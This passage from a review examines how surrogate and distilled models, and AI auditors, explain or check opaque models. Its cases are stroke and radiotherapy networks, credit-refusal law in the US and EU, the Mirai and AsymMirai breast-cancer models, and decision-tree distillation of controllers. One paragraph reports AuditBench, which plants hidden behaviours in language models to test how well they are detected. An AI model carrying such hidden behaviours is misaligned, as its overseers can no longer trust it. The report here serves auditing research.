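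One network in that study learned its flaw from altered training data, which is more realistic. Liu and Yang lowered the recorded death rate of women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. This shifted the log-odds by 3 in the data but by only 1.6 in the trained network. Astra found the group in all six runs with the calculator and identified the age limit almost exactly, while a script put it at 70. In the stroke study, Liu and Yang added the flaws directly to the output, so each had its full strength and a sharp boundary. Flaws that a model learns from bad data may be weaker and harder to find.

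In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, audit networks from their weights alone, without a calculator or a surrogate. The networks had 433 to 4,801 parameters and decided whether a radiotherapy planning request should go to a physicist. A written protocol of four rules defined the right answer. Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. These were all 15 that ignored a rule or had a shifted threshold, and one of the three that misbehaved within a narrow range of one input.

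Simpler tests were faster here too. The same language model found the ignored rules and the shifted threshold within about three minutes, using at most 150 test requests and without access to the weights. It examined one network for each flaw. A program that compared the networks' decisions with the protocol separated all the flawed networks from the healthy ones in 0.4 seconds. But such a program needs an exact statement of the right answer, which does not exist for a stroke patient's risk of death.

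Opus 5.5 had more trouble with healthy networks. It cleared two of five on its own and a third, tentatively, only when told to answer at once. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. In the stroke study, the auditor reported no problems in only 3 of the 24 runs on clean models. Neither audit could reliably recognize a model without flaws, which a hospital would need in order to know whether a model is safe to use.

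### Flaws that nobody announced

The 96% applies to large flaws of three kinds that the prompt described. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what Astra would find without being told what kinds of flaw to look for, which is where a language model would need to outperform a script.

In the radiotherapy study, the four pilot networks had a fault that Nusrat and Nusrat had not planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, the networks wrongly sent it to automated planning 24% to 28% of the time. Opus 5.5 found the planted flaw in all four networks but did not report this one, even though its instructions listed the rule that the networks were breaking. It may have stopped looking after finding one serious flaw. The stroke study couldn't detect this behavior because each model had only one planted flaw.

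People also have difficulty finding flaws they haven't been told about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 participants to judge image classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal. Participants who didn't know about the possible signals failed to detect this reliance with any of the three explanation methods. For those who did know, only one method helped, and only when the signal was visible in the image. These methods were not surrogates, so the study is only indirect evidence about auditing surrogates.

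Detection rates also depend on how researchers plant the flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models and found that success at detecting them varied greatly with the training method used to plant them.

The stroke results come from one auditor and one data set, and the data are old. *The International Stroke Trial database* (Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska, 2011) reports that none of the patients received clot-dissolving drugs and few hospitals had stroke units. The age of the data matters little for the planted flaws, because a program drew them at random. But the trial is public and much analysed, so Astra may have used some of its published results when proposing relationships. If so, 11% could be too high an estimate for a data set Astra had never encountered.

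## Credit refusals: giving reasons from an approximate model

Rejected loan applicants get a letter listing reasons, and if the lender's model is opaque, those reasons may come from a surrogate. Applicants can't check the reasons by querying the lender's model, as a program could when a language model reported a problem in one of the stroke models. American and European law both entitle rejected applicants to an explanation, but the rules now in force don't mention surrogates.

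### The American duty to give reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes adverse action, such as refusing a loan, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit, must give the applicant specific reasons in writing or tell them how to get those reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, says the lender must include the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score or failed to meet internal standards.

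The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says in its official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can name only factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out a principal one even if it sounds odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the lender has to mention it in the letter. But the lender can simply write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it mattered, and the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

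Lenders may choose their own method of selecting reasons, within limits. The CFPB describes two methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average among all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

These methods suit a scorecard that assigns points to each factor. A neural network has no such points, so the lender has to estimate what each input contributed. One way is to fit an additive surrogate and read the points from it.

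### The same refusal for a different reason

Suppose a lender requires 100 points, and an applicant gets 74 from both the lender's model and its surrogate. The table shows how each total breaks down, although in practice the lender would see only the surrogate's column. For simplicity, people who just pass have the same averages in both models.

| Factor | Average for people who just pass | Applicant, lender's model | Applicant, surrogate |
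|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 4 | 30 |
| Debt | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| Income | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 74 |

Both models refuse the applicant with identical scores, so any fidelity measure that compares outputs counts her as a perfect match. But the refusal letter will give debt as the reason, even though the lender's model refused her because of her short credit history and her debt did not lower her score.

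Suppose she then pays off all her debt, which earns the maximum of 45 points for debt in either model. Her score would be 105 in the surrogate, enough for approval, but only 79 in the lender's model, so the lender would refuse her again. And if her history looks short only because a credit bureau has lost track of an old account, the letter gives her no reason to look for the mistake.

This can easily happen when two inputs are correlated, as in Lakkaraju and colleagues' example. If most applicants with short credit histories also have high debts, a surrogate that relies only on debt will correctly predict that they are refused but give the wrong reason.

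The lender could catch the error with two queries to its own model. Changing her debt to a typical level for people who just pass leaves her score at 74, but changing her credit history in the same way raises it to 100. Changing one input at a time doesn't always work. If a bankruptcy and a high debt are each enough for a refusal, removing only one still leads to a refusal, so the lender has to try removing both together.

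Under the official interpretations, the letter in this example is inaccurate because it omits the principal reason and gives another that wasn't a principal reason. Two other passages in the same comments support that reading. If a lender uses both a scorecard and human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, and a surrogate used only to word the letters isn't one of those stages. A separate law also requires lenders to disclose the key factors behind a credit bureau's score, but the CFPB warns that disclosing them doesn't satisfy the duty to explain the lender's own decision. Neither passage prevents a lender from using a surrogate to find reasons that are correct for its model.

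### The CFPB's 2022 circular

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) concluded that the duty to explain credit refusals also covers opaque models. Under this reading, lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own model is no defence.

Its only comment on surrogates is in an endnote about all explanation methods that lenders apply to a finished model. According to the endnote, such explanations "approximate models", and lenders must still be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The CFPB therefore neither banned nor approved surrogates. It made the lender responsible for showing that the approximation was accurate but didn't specify a test or a pass mark. A high agreement rate would be a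 poor test, because even the surrogate in the example could pass it.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with a later one about sample forms for refusal letters. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the agency was still reviewing its guidance.

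The Act, Regulation B and the official interpretations are not on the list, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the agency did not question the content of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. NCLC (2025) also explains how consumer lawyers can still use them in litigation, though a withdrawn document presumably carries less weight with a judge. The agency has, however, withdrawn its explicit demand that lenders validate their approximations.

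### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In the leading case on what this means, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The claim doesn't fail just because one company assessed her and another refused her. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that since a 2023 ruling, a credit score has itself counted as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

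Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. This was a worse explanation than the surrogate in the example because it didn't even match the decision.

The Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give CK. The expert wanted her to have the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

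The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, did not adopt this list. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the actual profiling result differed from the one CK was told, the company had to explain how it reached the actual result.

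The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested that the Austrian court might find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation works well for opaque models because a lender can calculate it by querying the model directly, without a surrogate. The applicant in the example would learn that a longer credit history would have got her the loan and that less debt would not, whereas if the lender ran the same test on its surrogate, she would be told the opposite.

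Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, as Dun & Bradstreet did. The judges ruled that a company making this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This gives someone outside the company a chance to compare an explanation with the model behind it. The judges didn't discuss approximate explanations, but a reason that played no part in the model's decision does not seem to describe principles "actually applied".

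### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers fully automated decisions. The EU's AI Act adds a right that also applies when a person makes the final decision based on a high-risk system's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

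Article 86 does not specify how to explain a model that nobody can read. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual that Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, recommends giving the main criteria and how much each one counted. It accepts that a complete account of every parameter in a complex model is probably impossible, but warns companies not to treat this as permission to leave things out. It also notes that the Act sets no direct penalty for breaching Article 86.

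*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should guide the reading of Article 86 and calls for official guidelines. If courts agree, a lender's explanation would have to describe what its model did even when a loan officer made the final decision.

The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The article formally applies already, because the AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

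However, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), by another Irish law firm, William Fry, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines confirm the later date for that rule. A lender could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. The European Union also amended the Act so that it applies to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this could let a private lender keep an old credit model outside Article 86 for as long as it makes no significant design changes. The preamble describes the exemption mainly as a grace period for the companies that supply such systems, so a court might read it more narrowly.

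| Text | Standing in December 2026 | What the reasons must describe | Position on surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B and its interpretations | In force | The principal factors actually scored | Silent |
| CFPB circular of 2022 | Withdrawn | The same | Acceptable only if the lender can validate them |
| Dun & Bradstreet ruling | In force | The procedure and principles actually applied | Silent |
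| Article 86 | Formally applies, practical start uncertain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Silent |

### Testing the reasons

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford tested explanation tools from seven technology companies, as well as open-source ones, on credit models. They checked whether the factors a tool picked out drove the model's predictions, and whether different tools picked the same ones. Some tools did well, but the results varied, and no tool was best for every model and purpose. A lender therefore has to test a tool on the lender's own model rather than rely on the tool's general reputation.

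Average accuracy isn't enough for refusal letters, because each person refused has a right to an accurate reason. Suppose a lender checks 200 letters against its model and finds that 10 give a wrong main reason, an error rate of 5% with a 95% interval from about 2% to 8%. If the lender refuses 100,000 people a year, about 5,000 of them will get a wrong reason. Querying its own model costs a lender very little, so it could check every letter before sending it.

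### The case for approximate reasons

Lenders can point out that every refusal letter simplifies, since four short phrases can't describe a model with hundreds of inputs, and that the law doesn't require them to. For a time the CFPB was encouraging about this. *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), by the American law firm Goodwin, describes a 2020 post in which the agency's head of fair lending wrote that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" for AI. The agency later added a warning that the post described the requirements incompletely.

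A lender can also argue that a denial may have no single main reason, even when the scorecard is fully transparent. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for credit history and 30 for debt. Compared with applicants who just pass, who average 25 and 40, she falls short by 5 and 10, so the main reason is debt. Compared with all applicants, who average 35 and 42, she falls short by 15 and 12, so the main reason is credit history. The CFPB accepts both methods. If two approved methods can give different main reasons for a transparent model's decision, it seems harsh to demand one exact answer for an opaque model's. A strict rule might also push lenders back to simpler models, and some people whom the complex model would have approved could then be denied loans.

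The objection is that both CFPB methods use the points that decided the case and differ only in the average they compare them with, whereas a surrogate can supply points from a different model. In the earlier example, the applicant had 40 of a possible 45 points for debt, so her shortfall on debt could be at most 5, whichever average the lender used. Her shortfall on credit history was 26 compared with people who just pass. Debt could be the main reason only if the average for credit history were below 9 points.

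The lender can avoid the error and keep its complex model by using a surrogate to suggest reasons and then querying the model to confirm them. For some applicants, it may find no short list of reasons that passes this check. Under the circular, lenders were not supposed to use a model in that situation. Without the circular, they have to decide for themselves whether to use one, but a letter with an inaccurate reason still breaches Regulation B.

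## Mirai and AsymMirai: a simpler model built from what a cancer predictor relies on

A lender can test a surrogate's reason by changing one fact about an applicant and querying its own model again. The same test fails on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, because it contains millions of pixels and changing one has almost no effect. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) instead replaced the images of one breast with copies of the other's. Mirai, a neural network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms, then predicted low risk. They built a simpler model around the left-right differences that the copying had removed.

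### How Mirai works

A routine screening examination consists of four images, showing each breast from above and at an angle. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* lists the four components Mirai uses to process them. An image encoder turns each image into a grid of numbers called features. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, combines the features from all four images. A third component estimates risk factors such as age, so Mirai can run without a questionnaire. The fourth starts from a base risk and adds an amount for each year to give the risk of cancer within one, two, three, four and five years. According to Yala (2021), in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk*, one network covers all five because separate networks could give a woman a higher risk of cancer within two years than within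 five, which is impossible.

Mirai's developers trained it on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. They later tested it on 62,185 patients at seven sites in five countries, according to *Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk*. They designed it to predict future cancers, not to detect existing ones. The two are harder to separate in one-year predictions, because a tumour that doctors find ten months later may already be in the image.

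### The mirrored mammograms

Donnelly and colleagues seem to have made the discovery by accident. They wanted to run Mirai on public data sets with images of only one breast, but Mirai needs both, so they flipped each image and used it as the missing side. Mirai predicted a low risk for everyone. They then took complete examinations and replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai still predicted a low risk, even when the image showed a lesion that needed attention.

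Anyone with query access could run this experiment, and it is strong evidence that Mirai needs a left-right difference to predict high risk. It doesn't show that Mirai uses only that difference. For example, if Mirai multiplied tissue density by the difference between the breasts, it would still give mirrored images a low score, but density would matter a great deal for real women. Mirai's training data also contained no perfectly symmetrical pairs, because real breasts are never exactly symmetrical, and networks can behave oddly on unfamiliar inputs.

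*SideAge-RiskNet* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that had linked left-right differences to near-term cancer risk. Donnelly therefore overstated slightly when he said, in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), that people had previously used these differences only to detect cancer, not to predict it.

### Building AsymMirai

AsymMirai keeps the design of Mirai's image encoder and its learned features but drops the transformer. In its place is a short calculation, which the model carries out separately for the images from above and the images at an angle:

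1. Line up the left and right feature grids, with one of them flipped, and take the absolute difference between the features at each place.
2. Within a small neighbourhood, keep the largest difference for each feature. This allows for breasts that are slightly out of line.
3. Combine the differences at each place, using learned weights, into one asymmetry score.
4. Take the highest asymmetry score anywhere in the view.

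The risk score is the average of the two views' highest scores. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, write the calculation as

D = |Z_right − Z_left|

Δ(h, w) = ‖W M(h, w)‖

risk = ½ (max Δ from above + max Δ at an angle)

where Z is a feature grid, M is D after step 2, W holds the learned weights, and (h, w) is a place in the grid. Suppose there are only two features and W leaves them unchanged. If they differ by 0.3 and 0.4 at some place, the asymmetry there is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If that is the highest value in one view and the highest in the other is 0.3, the risk score is 0.4. Donnelly and colleagues call scores from 0.25 to 0.5 moderate.

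The program draws a red box around the place with the highest score in each view. The box covers a twenty-fifth of the image, and it shows exactly where the score came from. Most heat maps for neural networks only estimate this after the fact.

But the encoder is as opaque as it was in Mirai. It has millions of weights, and the features it produces have no names. A radiologist can see where AsymMirai finds the largest difference between the breasts, but not what kind of difference the encoder detected. She can look at the tissue in the box and guess, but her guess may be wrong.

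Ghosh and colleagues report that Donnelly's team trained AsymMirai on real cancer diagnoses, not on Mirai's scores, so unlike the other surrogates, it isn't strictly a distilled model. Its only links to Mirai are the shared encoder and the mechanism that the mirroring suggested. This makes agreement between the two harder to interpret, because any two models that predict cancer reasonably well will agree to some extent, even if they work differently.

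### Fidelity and cost

Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 patients from EMBED, a database of mammograms from Emory University in Atlanta. Fewer patients had enough follow-up for the longer prediction periods. Mirai gives a separate score for each of the five periods, while AsymMirai gives one score for all of them.

| Cancer within | Correlation of scores | Mirai AUC | AsymMirai AUC |
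|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 2 years | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 3 years | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 4 years | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 5 years | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

A correlation of 0.70 is low for a surrogate. Even the best linear rescaling of AsymMirai's scores accounts for only 49% of the variation in Mirai's, while the language model's surrogates in the stroke study accounted for about 98% of the variation in their teachers' outputs.

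Donnelly and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight and note that the two models' confidence intervals overlap in every period. However, both models scored the same women, so a paired test is the better comparison, and their paired tests gave p-values of 0.002 or less in every period. AsymMirai loses 15% of Mirai's advantage over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) at one year and 24% at five.

The choice of test data can matter just as much. An earlier test of Mirai on the same database included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed them, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71.

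### Similar AUCs, different women

Two models can have the same AUC and still rank almost every patient differently. Suppose Anna and Beth will develop cancer, and Carol and Dawn won't. One model ranks them, from highest risk to lowest, Anna, Carol, Beth, Dawn. Another ranks them Beth, Dawn, Anna, Carol. Of the four possible pairs of a woman who will develop cancer and one who won't, each model orders three correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But every woman moves two places between the rankings, and a clinic with one extra scan would offer it to Anna if it used the first model and to Beth if it used the second.

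The correlation gives a rough idea of how often this would happen with Mirai and AsymMirai. If both scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.70, only about 47% of the women in Mirai's top tenth would also be in AsymMirai's.

Real risk models flag different women. Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, ran Mirai and three other models on 112,621 British mammograms that radiologists had cleared, 1,225 of which were followed by cancer. The results are anonymized by model, as the companies required. The two best models had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.70, and the top 4% of their scores included 241 and 236 future cancers. But the cancers that the four models correctly flagged overlapped only partly, and many were flagged by just one model.

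Donnelly and colleagues admit that they cannot explain Mirai's decision when AsymMirai and Mirai disagree. They can only conclude that local left-right differences aren't the whole explanation in those cases. Mirai's transformer can in principle combine the features in any way, so AsymMirai doesn't show what else Mirai uses.

*Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction* (Mendes, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Klanecek and colleagues that estimated which breast contributed more to Mirai's prediction, using 1,210 images from before women's diagnoses. In the last year before diagnosis, it was usually the breast with the cancer. This pattern was weaker in earlier mammograms and close to chance five to seven years before diagnosis, though there were only 14 cases from that period. Mirai's long-range scores therefore probably rely on something other than early signs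 of the tumour itself. They could still rely on a difference between the breasts, but in tissue where no tumour later grows.

### What the red boxes revealed

The boxes make some of AsymMirai's mistakes easy to spot. Donnelly and colleagues give three examples of women it rated at moderate or high risk who did not develop cancer. One had implants in both breasts, but one of her four images left an implant out, which created an artificial difference. Another was badly positioned for the angled view of her left breast. The third had harmless calcium deposits in both breasts. A radiologist who sees the box over a positioning error can discount AsymMirai's score, whereas Mirai provides only a number.

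AsymMirai made these errors, but Mirai doesn't necessarily share them. The researchers picked the examples without knowing Mirai's scores. Mirai put two of the women in the 84th and 95th percentiles of risk, but it correctly put the woman with implants in the 20th, so an auditor who assumed that Mirai shared all three errors would have been wrong about her. Mirai may have gone wrong on the other two for the same reason as AsymMirai, but the matching scores don't prove it.

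AsymMirai's scores also seemed more reliable when the box stayed in roughly the same place from one screening to the next. Donnelly and colleagues measured this movement in women with repeat screenings. In 549 women, the box moved by no more than 40% of its own size, or about 20 by 24 millimetres. Among the 183 of them with enough follow-up, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.97), compared with 0.68 for all patients. The researchers also checked whether changes in Mirai's risk scores between screenings could indicate when to trust that model, but found no reliable sign.

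The AUC of 0.92 is much less certain than its interval suggests. Only five women in the stable group developed cancer (0.9%, compared with 2.6% in the whole database), so the calculation included at most five women with cancer. The researchers also seem to have chosen the 40% limit after seeing how the AUC changed at different limits. A fair test would fix the limit first and use new patients.

They had expected a stable box to mark abnormal tissue that would later become a tumour. In four of the five women, the box was on or next to the site of the later cancer. But most women with a stable box had breasts that had barely changed, and their risk was low. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model, builds on the idea and uses the same 40% limit. It treats a stable spot as persistently abnormal and gives it more weight in the risk score, which fits the four cancers better than the low-risk majority.

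### Failures that came with the encoder

Both models predicted cancer less well for African American patients than for White patients. The table shows their AUCs.

| Cancer within | African American, Mirai | African American, AsymMirai | White, Mirai | White, AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 5 years | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

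Donnelly and colleagues say that AsymMirai has this problem because it uses Mirai's encoder. African American patients made up less than 4% of the encoder's training data but 42% of the patients in EMBED. They suggest that retraining on more diverse data might help.

AsymMirai could have inherited the accuracy gap between the groups that Mirai already had, but its own gap is wider. At three years the gap is 0.08 for Mirai and 0.10 for AsymMirai, and at one year it is 0.07 and 0.11. The extra loss may come from the part that replaced the transformer, or it may be chance. The interval around each model's three-year figure for African American patients is about 0.05 either way, and the researchers did not test whether the loss of accuracy from Mirai to AsymMirai differed by race. They also did not report correlation with Mirai by race, so it is unclear whether AsymMirai's fidelity to Mirai differs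 between the groups too.

The performance gap between the two models also varied by age. At five years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.07 below Mirai's for women aged 50 to 70 but only 0.01 below for women under 50.

Evidence of a racial gap in Mirai itself is mixed. Its seven-site validation found similar performance for African American and White patients, as did a 2023 Chicago study by Omoleye and colleagues, which Mendes and colleagues also review.

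Sharing an encoder keeps the surrogate close to the teacher, because no fidelity gap can arise in the part they have in common. But if the encoder misses a kind of tissue damage altogether, both models will miss it, and comparing them won't reveal the fault. To find it, an auditor has to check the scores against real diagnoses or use a model with a different encoder.

AsymMirai may also have inherited a weakness on images from some X-ray machines, since all of Mirai's training images came from one manufacturer, Hologic. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* (Avendano, Marino and colleagues, 2024) tested Mirai on 3,110 Mexican women. Its AUC was 0.63 on Hologic images and 0.55 on images from the Italian manufacturer IMS. Only 11 women in the IMS group developed cancer, so the difference could be due to chance, but if Mirai's weakness is real, AsymMirai should share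 it.

### Later tests of AsymMirai

Later comparisons have not closely reproduced the loss of 0.05. Ding and colleagues ran both models on 4,480 EMBED examinations and on 248 from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.

| Test | Mirai, 1 year | AsymMirai, 1 year | Mirai, 5 years | AsymMirai, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donnelly and colleagues, EMBED | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Ding and colleagues, EMBED | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
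| Ding and colleagues, Cedars-Sinai | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

On EMBED, the loss in performance was about twice what Donnelly and colleagues had found, and at Cedars-Sinai, AsymMirai's five-year predictions were little better than guessing. But the Cedars-Sinai test set is tiny, and only 18 of the EMBED examinations were followed by a cancer within a year. Ding and colleagues were also promoting their own model, which beat both Mirai and AsymMirai.

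Ghosh and colleagues replaced the encoder with one that had learned to match mammograms with radiologists' written reports, so they could link parts of a prediction to sentences in a report. They attached it to both designs and trained the resulting models partly or wholly on Mirai's scores, which makes them distilled models in the usual sense. On patients from Boston, the new AsymMirai's AUC was 26% to 36% higher than the original's. The version that kept a transformer was better still, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with Mirai's 0.87. Much of AsymMirai's weakness therefore seems to come from its encoder or its training, but reducing everything to the largest local difference also lowers accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their models may have inherited biases from Mirai through its scores.

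Other researchers study Mirai without building a replacement. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) describes a method that searches many patients' images for recurring patterns and measures how each pattern relates to Mirai's predicted risk. Researchers could use this method to name some of the features that AsymMirai leaves unnamed.

### Image-based risk prediction in 2026

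Mirai is no longer the most accurate model of its kind. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (Wang, Cockmartin and colleagues, 2026) tested it against three others on Swedish data. For cancers that appeared between screenings, Mirai had an AUC of 0.76 and Transpara Risk, a commercial model, had 0.81. For cancers up to seven years ahead, the figures were 0.71 and 0.74. Transpara Risk combines separate scores for suspicious spots, tissue texture and breast density, so its last stage is easier to follow than Mirai's transformer. Some of those scores come from opaque components, much like AsymMirai's encoder, but in this comparison the more readable structure did not come with lower accuracy.

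Newer models use more data or look further ahead. HospiMedica International's *AI Tool Predicts Breast Cancer Risk Years Ahead Using Routine Mammograms* (2026) reports that BRAIx, from a team led by St Vincent's Institute of Medical Research in Melbourne, estimates four-year risk. BRAIx was trained on data from about 397,000 women, according to Science Media Centre Spain. Another model predicts ten-year risk, but DenseBreast-info's *Can AI Predict Breast Cancer Risk 10 Years in Advance?* says it is still uncertain how doctors should use its scores to choose women for extra screening.

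Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, used Mirai itself at a public hospital to choose women for a same-day reading. It flagged 525 of 4,145 women, and these women had 17 of the 25 cancers that screening found. That is 32 cancers per 1,000 flagged women, compared with about 2 per 1,000 of the others. On certain days the hospital offered flagged women an immediate reading. Those who accepted typically got their result in 13 minutes, while flagged women on other days typically waited over three hours.

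The radiologists knew that a woman was high-risk but not which part of the image had raised her score. Chung and colleagues deliberately withheld that kind of help because it might have anchored the radiologists' judgement. This is a reasonable concern, since a red box could draw attention away from a tumour elsewhere in the breast. A box from AsymMirai would carry a further risk in this clinic, because it would mark the tissue behind AsymMirai's score and not necessarily the tissue behind the Mirai score that had brought the woman there.

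## Decision trees that replace neural network controllers

A controller's mistakes change the situations it faces next, whereas AsymMirai's misjudgment of one woman's risk doesn't affect the next woman's mammogram. A surrogate that steers a car slightly too far to the left makes its next decision from a position the teacher may never have been in. It can therefore drive off the road even if it matches the teacher in 99% of the situations the teacher encountered.

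The teachers in this section are mostly policies trained by reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, such as a cart's position and speed. It earns a reward at each step, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over an episode, such as one game or one drive. In CartPole, a standard test task, the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it and gets one point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. The policy is usually a neural network, which researchers distill into a decision tree so that people can read the policy or prove it is safe.

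### How small errors build up

The obvious method is to record the teacher's states and actions and fit a tree to them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this plain imitation often fails. Suppose an episode has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the surrogate departs from the teacher with probability ε in the states the teacher reaches. The first error can come at any step. After it, the surrogate may be in states that were missing from its training data, and it can go wrong at every step that remains. Its total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as

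T²ε

With 200 steps and one error per thousand decisions, that is 40. If each error affected only the step where it happened, the figure would be 0.2.

More recordings of the teacher don't necessarily improve the surrogate. Ross and colleagues trained a simple surrogate to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human player. The kart kept falling off the track however many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so the surrogate had no example of how to get out when it ended up pressed against one.

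### DAgger and VIPER

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Let the surrogate take control and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data and fit a new surrogate to all of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that does best in a separate test.

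After 15 rounds of this, the kart no longer fell off the track. In theory, the extra cost is now at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on the collected states and u is the most extra cost one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over afterwards. If u is 2, uTε is 0.4 in the example above, instead of 40.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled about 40,000 small policies and found that DAgger beat plain imitation on both simple control tasks and simulated robots. DAgger requires querying the teacher on states the student reaches, so an auditor who has only a file of past decisions, as in Distill-and-Compare, can't use it.

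DAgger's advantage also disappears when a single error is disastrous. If one wrong push drops the pole, u is as large as T. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this by giving more weight to the states where errors are expensive. Their algorithm, VIPER, follows DAgger's steps but draws each state s for training in proportion to

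V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the teacher takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, V(s) is the expected future reward if the teacher also chooses the first action, and the minimum is over all actions. If the worst action lowers the expected reward by 0.1 points in one state and 2 points in another, VIPER samples the second state 20 times as often. VIPER needs the teacher's estimates of future reward as well as its actions. When a network gives only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of the reward estimates.

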